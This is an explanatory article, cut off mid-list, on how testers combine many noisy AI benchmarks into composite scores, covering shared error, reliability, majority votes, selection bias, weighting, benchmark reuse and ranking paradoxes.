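# Combining many weak tests into one judgement of an AI model

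## What it means to judge a model from many weak tests

Developers, customers and government testers usually compare large AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each benchmark covers a narrow kind of work, its answer key usually contains some mistakes, and running the same model again gives a slightly different score. Testers therefore average many benchmarks into one overall score, which can be more trustworthy than the individual scores, though sometimes it only looks more precise. Psychologists and examiners have faced the same problem with human tests for over a century, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

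In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same overall score, 53. The score comes from version 4.3 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Each model did better on some of the benchmarks. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects that run over several weeks, and on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Astra did better on AutomationBench-AA, where a model has to complete workflows across business software, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it works by typing commands into a computer. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%.

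The published score of 53 doesn't show why the two models tied. They may be about equally capable, or they may have different strengths that happen to cancel out under these weights. In the second case, a buyer with one job in mind should ignore the 53 and look at the individual test scores. Some of the gaps between the models on those tests may also be due to chance in that run.

### Probes, items and composite scores

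A probe is any single test whose result gives information about a model, such as one question, one benchmark or one judge's vote. An item is one question or task within a benchmark. A composite score is one number that combines the results of several probes. The Intelligence Index is a composite score, and so is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which a research organisation fits to published benchmark results.

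A single probe can itself combine several smaller probes. The Intelligence Index counts AA-Briefcase as one probe, but AA-Briefcase combines a checklist of requirements with judgements of analytical quality and presentation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 rating points higher on AA-Briefcase overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on the checklist and analysis but worse on presentation.

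Researchers who study the inside of models use "probe" more narrowly, to mean a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Such a classifier might estimate whether the model is treating a statement as true. A single reading from the classifier is also a probe in the wide sense, and the same statistics apply. Readings vary from one text to the next, and ten classifiers trained on the same labelled examples will all be affected by the same labelling mistakes.

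### What makes a probe weak

The most obvious way a test can be weak is by having few items. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so each task is worth 1.5 percentage points, and Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to fewer than five tasks. Some benchmarks are even smaller, such as the 40-problem physics test that Artificial Analysis lists in version 5.0.1 of the index.

Items can also be too easy or too hard to tell the models apart, because every model passes or every model fails. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from version 4.2 because the leading models had saturated it. How a test is marked also affects its difficulty. Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a rule.

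Some items are also marked wrongly, and until someone finds the fault, it looks like a failure of the model. In the same update, the company corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of AA-LCR, a long-document benchmark. It also changed the grading of SciCode so that correct but slow code no longer risked being counted as a failure.

The last weakness is that a test may be only loosely related to the quality it is meant to measure. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's rating fell about 45 points below its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis also observed that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rating could reflect worse professional skill, or a tendency to stop early that a user could fix with a different instruction. The difference matters to a buyer, but the rating alone cannot distinguish between the two.

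### Noise, shared error, reliability and validity

Suppose we use Terminal-Bench 4.0 to measure models' skill at practical computer work. Signal is the part of the differences between their results that comes from that skill.

Noise is the part of a result that would change if someone repeated the measurement. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The company therefore runs each task three times and averages the results. A different set of 66 tasks of the same kind would also give a different score. That variation counts as noise if repeating the measurement includes choosing new tasks, as it should for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about computer work in general. Running the same 66 tasks three times does not reduce it.

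The standard error measures noise as the typical distance between the score a tester obtained and the average score over endless repetitions of the test. For example, Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google's own figure of 86.4% is within one standard error of that, so there is no reason to think the two results conflict. As a rough rule, a gap needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

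On Terminal-Bench, each model's score has a standard error of between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how often the three runs of a task agree. If the errors of the two scores were independent, the gap between the models would have a standard error of 5 to 9 points, and a lead of 7.1 would be weak evidence. The standard error of the gap is probably smaller than that, because both models attempted the same tasks, and if they tend to fail the same ones, some of the error from the choice of tasks cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A task-by-task comparison would show how much smaller.

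Shared error pushes many probes the same way, so averaging does not remove it. If the time limit on Terminal-Bench were too short for models that write at length before they act, for example, such a model would fail tasks it could have solved, and it would fail them again on the second and third runs. This example is hypothetical. With an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that its limits mostly stopped runs that were stuck in a loop, and saw no consistent effect on performance.

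Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, used certain models to filter its questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that the set may be biased against those models. More questions from the same set would carry the same bias. Two benchmarks can also share an error. Artificial Analysis uses a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether answers match the key on both Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, so if Luna is lenient towards a certain style of answer, both results are affected. For AA-Briefcase, it bases each verdict on a panel of three judge models from different developers, which should reduce the effect of a judge's preference for models from its own family but would not remove a preference that all three judges share.

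Noise and shared error can be hard to tell apart in published figures. On September 4 Artificial Analysis gave Astra 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, and on September 9 it gave 31%. Neither announcement explains the change, and a rerun could easily produce it. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 28.2% to 27%, so a change in procedure may have affected both, though two models are too few to tell.

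Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two benchmarks have a high positive correlation if models that do better than average on one also tend to do better than average on the other. A correlation of zero means there is no linear relationship between the scores. Correlated scores are often a good sign, since two tests of the same skill should agree, but correlated errors are harmful because the second test repeats part of the first one's mistake. The effective number of signals is the number of independent tests whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. For twenty benchmarks, it might be twenty if their errors are independent, but only three if their errors are correlated.

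Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. One could estimate it by splitting the 66 terminal tasks into two halves, scoring fifty models on each half, and checking whether both halves rank the models in the same order. The result depends on which models are included. If the fifty models range from weak to excellent, their order will be much the same on almost any half, but the top five may change places each time. A benchmark can therefore have high reliability over a whole leaderboard and still be of little use for choosing between the top two models.

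By definition, reliability gives no protection against shared error. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies statistical frameworks from psychology to AI. The oldest of these, classical test theory, writes an observed score as *X = T + E*, where *E* is random error and *T*, the "true score", is the average that a test-taker would get over endless hypothetical repetitions. If a time limit makes a model fail four tasks on every repetition, it lowers *T* itself, so the score is wrong in the same way each time.

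A test is valid if its score measures what its makers claim. Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They note that people trust a mercury thermometer because they understand how heat expands mercury, whereas for most benchmarks nobody has a comparable account of why a score goes up. Under this definition, Terminal-Bench is a valid test of general skill at terminal work only if that skill exists and it, rather than speed or familiarity with the tasks, causes the differences between models' scores. An older tradition treats validity as a matter of degree that grows with the supporting evidence. This is a real disagreement in philosophy of science, but testers only ever have evidence to go on, so both views lead to much the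 same checks.

### Three choices behind every overall score

One choice is which tests to include. In version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 led, and Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 followed within days and replaced two benchmarks that together carried 15% of the weight. Astra then tied with Fable 5.1 and led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points. Artificial Analysis publishes scores as whole numbers, so the underlying changes may have been small, but changing the tests was enough to turn Fable 5.1's lead into a tie. Over longer periods, the scale also changes. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 63 on the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in August and 51 on version 4.3.

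Another choice is how to weight the tests. Version 4.3 gave agent tasks and general tasks 30% each, and coding and science 20% each. Version 5.0.1 regrouped the benchmarks into four categories weighted at 25% each. Terminal-Bench counted for 10% of the total, so Astra's lead on it was worth 0.7 points. Doubling that weight could have broken the tie, depending on which other benchmarks had their weights reduced.

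Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* shows how much the choice and weighting of benchmarks matter for these two models. They tie at 53 overall, yet at their highest settings Fable 5.1 leads in the company's indices for finance (56 to 55), strategy (60 to 57), law (60 to 59) and healthcare (58 to 52). All four indices include the same four benchmarks, among them AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5.1 is strong, so the four leads are not independent confirmations. The finance and law indices list the same seven benchmarks, so their scores must differ because of the weights or the items that each index uses.

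Publishers also choose how to describe models and items. A single total describes a model as a point on a line. Raschka reports Mistral Large 4's total, 26.0, alongside its four category scores, which range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. These categories are hand-chosen features, meaning that people defined them in advance. The level of reasoning an item demands could be another.

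The alternative is to estimate the description from the data. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and the properties of the questions together. In the version with two parameters per item, the chance that an AI model answers correctly is σ(*a*(θ − β)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. θ is the AI model's latent ability, which is inferred from all its results. β is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Truong and Koyejo point out that a plain count of correct answers keeps all the information about ability only if every item has the same discrimination. Otherwise, some items should get more weight, so the choice of weights is connected to the choice of description.

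Richer versions give each model and each item a list of numbers instead of a single ability or difficulty. An algorithm fits these lists, called learned representations, to the table of right and wrong answers. Their entries have no preset meaning, and they can capture patterns that nobody had thought to categorize. But a person can interpret a hand-chosen feature directly and assign it to a new item before any model has attempted it.

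### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical theory can show what follows from given assumptions, such as how much a tenth probe adds when the errors of all ten have a certain correlation, but not what the correlation is in real benchmarks. Controlled experiments can identify causes by varying one thing at a time, such as the number of items or the choice of judges, though often in a simpler setting than the one that matters.

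Studies of real leaderboards use the models and benchmarks that people actually use. Researchers can estimate the effective dimensionality of the scores, a count of the independent directions in which benchmark scores vary across models, from the spread of eigenvalues (the amounts of variation along each direction). But they observe only that scores move together, and either a common ability or a common error can produce that pattern. Similarly, if an index fits published scores well, one number reproduces most of the table, but what that number measures is still a matter of interpretation.

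Prediction tests are harder to pass by accident. The researcher fits a score or a representation to some of the results and checks how well it predicts the held-out results. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researcher held out. Success on new items from familiar benchmarks is fairly weak evidence that the predictions will hold for a new kind of task.

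## Theory: what averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a tester runs *k* probes on one model and averages the results. Each result equals the value the tester wants to measure plus an error. The errors have a mean of zero and the same variance, *s*², so *s* is the typical size of one probe's error. Averaging helps because positive and negative errors partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on *k* and on *r*, the correlation between any two errors.

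The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair. Here there are *k* variances of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*²:

variance of the average = (*ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*²) / *k*² = *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance of the average is *s*²/*k*, so a tester can make it as small as they like by adding probes. If the errors are positively correlated, adding probes lowers the variance towards *rs*² but never below it.

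If 50 benchmarks each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error of the average is 3.4 points, so a tester who wrongly assumed independence would report less than half the real uncertainty. Averaging a million such benchmarks would only reduce the typical error to 3.2 points.

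### The effective number of signals

The same formula gives the effective number of signals:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Dividing *s*² by this number gives the variance of the average, as dividing by *k* does for independent probes. At a correlation of 0.1, 10 probes are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 50 to 8.5 and 100 to 9.2. The limit is 1/*r*, so at this correlation adding probes can never give the equivalent of more than 10 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3.

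In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled estimates from several sources whose errors may depend on one another. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on how precise the combined information can be.

Near the ceiling, a tester gains more by making probes less alike than by adding more of them. Halving the correlation among 50 probes from 0.1 to 0.05 raises their effective number from 8.5 to 14.5. Adding probes at the old correlation could never raise it that far.

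Real probes don't all correlate equally. The formula still holds for a plain average if *r* is the mean correlation over all pairs, but such an average may then be a poor choice. Suppose eight of ten benchmarks use the same judge model, so their errors correlate at 0.5, while the other two have independent errors. The average of all ten is as precise as an average of 2.6 independent benchmarks. If the tester first averages the eight into one result and then averages that with the other two, the equivalent number rises to 3.5.

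Only errors that differ between models affect a comparison of them. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by two points, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A judge that gives long answers higher scores does distort the comparison, because it raises some models' scores more than others'.

For real probes, estimates of *r* come from experiments with panels of AI judges and studies of leaderboards.

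### How a shared error can look like reliability

Measuring *r* is hard because testers see scores but rarely the errors in them. They can compute the correlation between two probes' scores across many models, but it reflects both the signal and any error the probes share.

If the probes share no error, the correlation is good news. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of a longer test. If each probe has reliability ρ, the average of *k* parallel probes has reliability

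*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Parallel probes measure the same thing equally well and have independent errors. For a probe with reliability 0.05, only 5% of the variance in models' scores comes from real differences between them, so the probe is almost useless alone. The average of 100 such probes has reliability 5/5.95, or 0.84. This increase is the best argument for combining many weak tests, but the returns diminish, and reaching 0.95 would take 361 parallel probes.

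Now suppose the probes share an error. Let each probe's scores have a variance of 1 across models. The trait the tester wants to measure contributes 0.05, a shared error such as the judge's preference for long answers contributes another 0.05, and the probe's own noise contributes the remaining 0.90. The three parts are unrelated.

Averaging 100 of these probes cuts the noise variance from 0.90 to 0.009. The trait and the shared error each stay at 0.05, because both are the same in every probe, so the total variance of the average is 0.109. Any two probes correlate at 0.10, which gives a reliability of 0.92 under the Spearman–Brown formula. This is higher than the 0.84 for probes with no shared error, but the trait makes up only 46% of the variance (0.05/0.109). With 1,000 probes, the apparent reliability would rise to 0.99, and the trait's share would still be just under half.

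The reliability figure is correct, since another 100 probes of the same kind would rank the models in much the same order. But much of that order would reflect the length of the models' answers.

The scores alone cannot show how much of the correlation between two probes comes from the trait and how much from shared error. The correlation depends on the sum of the two variances, which is 0.10 here, and it would be the same if the trait accounted for all of that sum or none of it. Testing more models would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Truong and Koyejo describe another possibility, that no common trait exists and items correlate because they affect one another directly. They note that data often cannot distinguish this account from one with a latent ability.

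To separate the trait from the shared error, the tester needs an outside criterion, a measure that depends on the trait but not on the error. For a coding test, it might be whether each model's programs still work after a month of use. If the criterion measured the trait perfectly, the average of the 100 probes would correlate with it at 0.68 in the misleading case, and at 0.96 if the trait accounted for the whole 0.10. Noise in real criteria lowers both figures, so the tester also needs to know how reliable the criterion is. A criterion scored by the same judge would share its bias toward long answers and would wrongly confirm the result.

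When no criterion is available, a tester can change the suspected cause of error, for example by rescoring the answers with a different judge or by limiting their length. If the ranking changes, the original scores depended on that choice. This method catches only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

### Majority votes

Some probes give a verdict instead of a number, such as a judge's view that an answer is right or wrong. The usual way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, and the classic result about it is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

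If nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

Voters who don't communicate can still cast correlated votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. If one voter is right, the evidence was probably not misleading, so the others are more likely to be right too. AI judges that never see each other's verdicts can still have similar training data, and the same persuasive wrong answer can mislead them all.

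Suppose three quarters of the cases are easy, and each voter is right on them 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each voter is right on them only 30% of the time. Voters are independent within each kind of case. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two voters being right is low, at 0.125. A panel of nine gets 70% of cases right, slightly below the 73% it would get if the voters were fully independent. But a very large panel gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every misleading case wrong, so its accuracy never rises above 75%. Someone who tested only the panel of nine could easily miss this limit.

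This is an instance of a more recent theorem in the same entry. It assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are held fixed, and that voters are competent more often than incompetent. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit set by how often the shared evidence points to the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty in avoiding this limit. Independence is plausible only if all the common causes are held fixed, but then in some cases every voter will be more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's other condition.

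Adding weaker voters can also make a majority worse. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, and all three judge independently, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

### Choosing the highest score

Averaging reduces noise, but picking the best result from a list favours models whose remaining errors happen to be positive. Suppose 20 models are equally good, and each gets a score with an independent, normally distributed error. The top score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the models' common true level. With a standard error of 4 points, typical of a small benchmark, that is 7.5 points, even though the top model has no real advantage. On a fresh test, we would expect it to score no better than the rest.

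The same thing happens when a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt and reports the best result, or when a tester tries several ways of weighting the benchmarks and publishes the one that gives the most striking ranking.

Significance tests have a similar problem. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no real difference. If a developer compares a new model with an equally good predecessor on 20 benchmarks, using an independent test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

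If the 20 models all answer the same questions, they share some of their error, and the shared part cancels when their scores are compared. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the top score exceeds the average of the 20 by 1.3 standard errors, compared with about 1.87 when the errors are independent.

The 20 significance tests produce one false alarm on average, however correlated their results are, but correlation makes false alarms more likely to occur together. If the results correlate at 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 42%, but when any occur, there are 2.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for independent tests. Several benchmarks then seem to confirm the same improvement when a single chance fluctuation has affected them all.

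Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests is a simple way to limit false alarms. With 20 tests, each must pass at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, but makes real differences harder to detect. Selection can be checked directly by running the winner again on new questions.

### Fitted weights and equal weights

A plain average gives a good probe and a poor one the same weight. If a tester has an outcome to predict, such as users' ratings of each model after a month of work, they can try to choose better weights by least squares. This method minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors on the models the tester has data for.

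The weights also fit chance features of the models used to estimate them. With *p* probes and *n* models, this adds about *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) times the noise variance to the expected squared error on a new model. The noise variance is the variance in the outcome that even the best weights could not predict. The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed, that they relate linearly to the outcome, and that the models are independent of one another.

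With 40 probes and 60 models, estimating the weights adds 40/19, or about 2.1, times the noise variance to the average squared error on new models. The total is then 3.1 times the noise variance. On the 60 models used for fitting, the average squared error would be only a third of the noise variance, so the weights would seem about nine times as accurate as they are. With 600 models, estimating the weights would add just 7% of the noise variance. Leaderboards often list several versions of the same model, which contribute less information than the same number of unrelated models.

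The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights are often good enough. He mainly criticized expert intuition, which did worse than simple formulas in the studies he reviewed, but he also compared equal weights with fitted ones. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three datasets.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights, checked on other cases | Best weights for the sample |
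|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights did slightly better for the students' grades, with nine cases per predictor, while fitted weights did clearly better for the psychiatric patients, with 78. Both results agree with Dawes's rule, taken from earlier simulations, that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. The faculty ratings are weaker evidence. With three predictors, overfitting should reduce accuracy only slightly, and the fitted weights came from half the sample, about 55 students. Chance could explain much of the gap between 0.38 and 0.48.

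Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights have little effect on the total. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated scores on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80. If *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.5, the two totals correlate at 0.93. Dawes tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each example, fixing only their signs. On average, they predicted about as well as formulas fitted to the experts' judgements.

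A footnote in the same article gives a formula that connects this with the effective number of signals. The correlation between an equal-weight average and an outcome equals the probes' mean correlation with the outcome, multiplied by the square root of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the mean correlation between the probes' scores. If 50 probes each correlate with the outcome at 0.2 and with one another at 0.1, their average correlates with the outcome at 0.58. An average of individually poor probes can therefore predict fairly well without any fitting.

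To average probes with equal weights, the tester must know which direction counts as better on each probe and put the scores on a common scale. Without a common scale, a benchmark on which models range over 60 points will outweigh one on which they range over 5. The probes also need to be reasonably similar in quality. Suppose one probe correlates with the outcome at 0.8, nine others are pure noise, and all ten are uncorrelated with each other. The equal-weight average correlates with the outcome at only 0.25. Least squares fitted to 60 models would put most of the weight on the good probe, and errors in the estimated weights would add only about a fifth of the noise variance to the prediction error.

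Shrinkage is a compromise between a plain average and least squares. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty for large weights, which makes them less sensitive to noise in the data. A variant penalises departures from equal weights. With few models, its result is close to a plain average, and with more models it approaches the least-squares answer. The tester chooses the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on held-out models. Shrinkage helps most when the probes differ in quality but there are too few models to estimate every weight freely.

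Many composite scores, including the Intelligence Index, have no outcome to fit, so people must choose the weights. Dawes also discussed this situation, using the example of a university that wants to admit students who will flourish over a whole career, which it cannot measure at the time. He recommended choosing sensible predictors and adding them up. His results suggest that reasonable people who disagree about the weights will produce similar rankings overall, though they may still order two nearly tied models differently.

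### Asking many questions of one test set

Developers use benchmark results to decide what to build next, which makes selection harder to correct for. If they fix the set of models before anyone sees the test questions, the bias in the top score grows slowly with the number of models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives a bound for this case. With *t* models and *n* questions scored between 0 and 1, the top score exceeds that model's true score by at most √(ln(2*t*)/(2*n*)) on average. For 1,000 questions, that is 4.3 percentage points with 20 models and 6.4 points with 2,000.

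The bound no longer applies once developers use earlier scores to choose later models, because the models then depend on the test questions. This can happen even if the questions stay secret. To guarantee accurate scores for *k* models chosen this way, an evaluator needs a number of questions that grows with the square root of *k*. For models fixed in advance, the number grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Going from a thousand models to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

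Yet benchmarks have often stayed useful despite heavy reuse. When researchers collected new images for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, models' scores changed but their ranking mostly did not. An analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little serious overfitting. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt offered an explanation in 2015. They proved that a leaderboard can return to logarithmic growth if it publishes a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Developers who respond only to clear improvements act much as if they used such a leaderboard.

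Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria and users choose how to weight them. In their setting, the evaluator only has to report the best value so far, within a fixed error, under whichever weighting a user requests. For any fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with the logarithm of *k*, but it reaches the square-root rate once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log *k*. Between these two cases, the extra test data needed because users adapt to feedback grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

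The reason is that many models can be "best" at once. For example, three models might be tested on two tasks, with error rates of 10% and 90% for the first model, 40% and 40% for the second, and 90% and 10% for the third. The first is best if only task one counts, the second if the tasks are weighted equally, and the third if only task two counts. On a leaderboard with one ranking, a submission that sets no record reveals little about the hidden questions, but with many possible weightings, each submission in a long series can set a record under one of them and so reveal something.

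The square-root result holds even if the evaluator names only an approximate winner and gives no scores, and even if the weightings are fixed in advance. Limiting users to one criterion at a time helps a great deal, because the number of questions needed then reaches the square-root rate only when the number of criteria is proportional to *k*. These are worst-case results with unspecified constants, so the operator of a ten-category leaderboard can't use them to calculate how many questions it needs.

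To see whether the weakness exists in real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four collections of language-model tests. They chose two models and created thousands of "routers", each of which assigns every question at random to one of the two models. They kept the routers that looked good in the leaderboard's feedback and built a final router that follows their majority vote. Each router has at most a small accidental advantage on those questions, and the vote combines these advantages much as a jury's vote combines its members' real knowledge.

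They compared two kinds of feedback. One reveals the overall score only when it sets a new record. The other reveals a router's scores on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials.

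| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

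No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Task scores made the attack more effective on every benchmark, but overall records alone produced false winners in most trials on three of the four. The attackers made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, deliberately searching for routers that scored well by chance. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development selects such routers unintentionally. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle doesn't settle this either, because it comes mainly from leaderboards with a single ranking.

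An evaluator can make the attack harder by withholding small improvements. On HELM Capabilities, when the evaluator released results only for gains of more than half a percentage point, the rate of false winners fell from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores and from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records. Larger margins reduced the rate further but can also hide real progress.

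## Theory: how the rule of combination changes the ranking

A tester can combine benchmarks by averaging the raw scores, by putting the scores on a common scale before averaging them, or by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. The choice can change the ranking even if every score is exact, because each rule depends on different assumptions about what a score means.

The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for three models on five benchmarks, and the results of four rules.

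| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean score | Mean standardised score | Win rate | Models beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 75 | 55 | 40 | 50 | 57.0 | 0.46 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 61 | 71 | 51 | 70 | 80 | 66.6 | 0.28 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 | 46 | 56 | 56.4 | −0.74 | 20% | 0 |

B leads on mean score and win rate, while A leads on standardised score and by majority.

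### What each rule assumes

The mean score gives a point on every benchmark the same weight. A is 4 points ahead of B on each of the first three benchmarks, but B is 30 points ahead on the last two, so B has the higher mean. Ranking B first is reasonable if a 30-point lead reflects a much larger difference in ability than a 4-point lead, but not if benchmarks 4 and 5 simply spread the models out more. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *VOTE'N'RANK* that averaging also assumes a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another, which a user may not accept.

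To standardise the scores, a tester subtracts each benchmark's mean and divides by its standard deviation across the models. On benchmark 1 the mean is 62 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so A's 65 becomes 1.39. Standardising assumes that a typical gap between models matters equally on every benchmark, even one where the models' scores are close and differ mostly by chance. The result also depends on which models are in the table. If C had scored 40 points lower on the first three benchmarks, A and B would look almost equal there, and B would lead overall. The tester can avoid this by taking the mean and standard deviation from a fixed reference group.

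A model's win rate is the share of the other models that it outscores, averaged over the benchmarks. If there are no ties, it gives the same ranking as the mean rank or the Borda count, a method from social choice theory that awards points by rank. With three models, first place on a benchmark earns two points, second place one and last place none. The win rate uses only the order of the scores, so it can combine measures such as accuracy and running time. But it counts every step in rank equally, whether the scores differ by one point or thirty.

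Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it scores higher on more than half of the benchmarks. Model A beats both B and C by three benchmarks to two. The rule requires no assumptions about the benchmarks' scales, and other models' scores don't affect the comparison between two models.

### Added models and majority cycles

With only A and B in the table, A leads on rank points by 3 to 2, because it wins three of the five benchmarks. Adding C gives the order A-B-C on three benchmarks and B-C-A on two. B now overtakes A, with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points to A's 3 × 2 = 6, although the order of A and B hasn't changed on any benchmark. C comes between them on benchmarks 4 and 5, so B's lead over A on each of those is two points instead of one.

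Pairwise majority avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. Suppose three benchmarks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Any ranking of the three models therefore contradicts at least one majority result. Rank points give a three-way tie.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in published results from HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each test. They combined metrics instead of benchmarks, using HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three models formed a cycle. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and produced shorter output, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and produced shorter output. After searching many combinations of models and metrics, they found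 at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

One ranking in world history ordered 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, running time and length. Adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but its running time was between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a new system changes the order of the existing ones. They used GLUE, an older language benchmark with nine datasets, and its harder successor SuperGLUE. Starting with two random systems from the leaderboard, they added the others one at a time and repeated the experiment 50 times. On GLUE, with 30 systems, the order under rank points changed about 8 times per run. The order under the mean score never changed, because each system's mean depends only on its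 own results.

They also tested rules that turn majority results into a full ranking even when there is a cycle. The Copeland rule, for example, scores each system by the number of systems it beats minus the number that beat it. This always gives a ranking, though often with ties. But the score again depends on which systems are present, and adding new systems changed the order 2.8 times per run on GLUE.

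The choice of rule had a large effect on the rank of GLUE's human baseline, which comes from people doing the same tasks. The baseline came 15th by mean score but second by number of first places, because people had the best scores on several tasks. Rofin and colleagues note that no correct ranking exists to show which rule is right.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. With at least three models and more than one benchmark, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

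- It gives an answer for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
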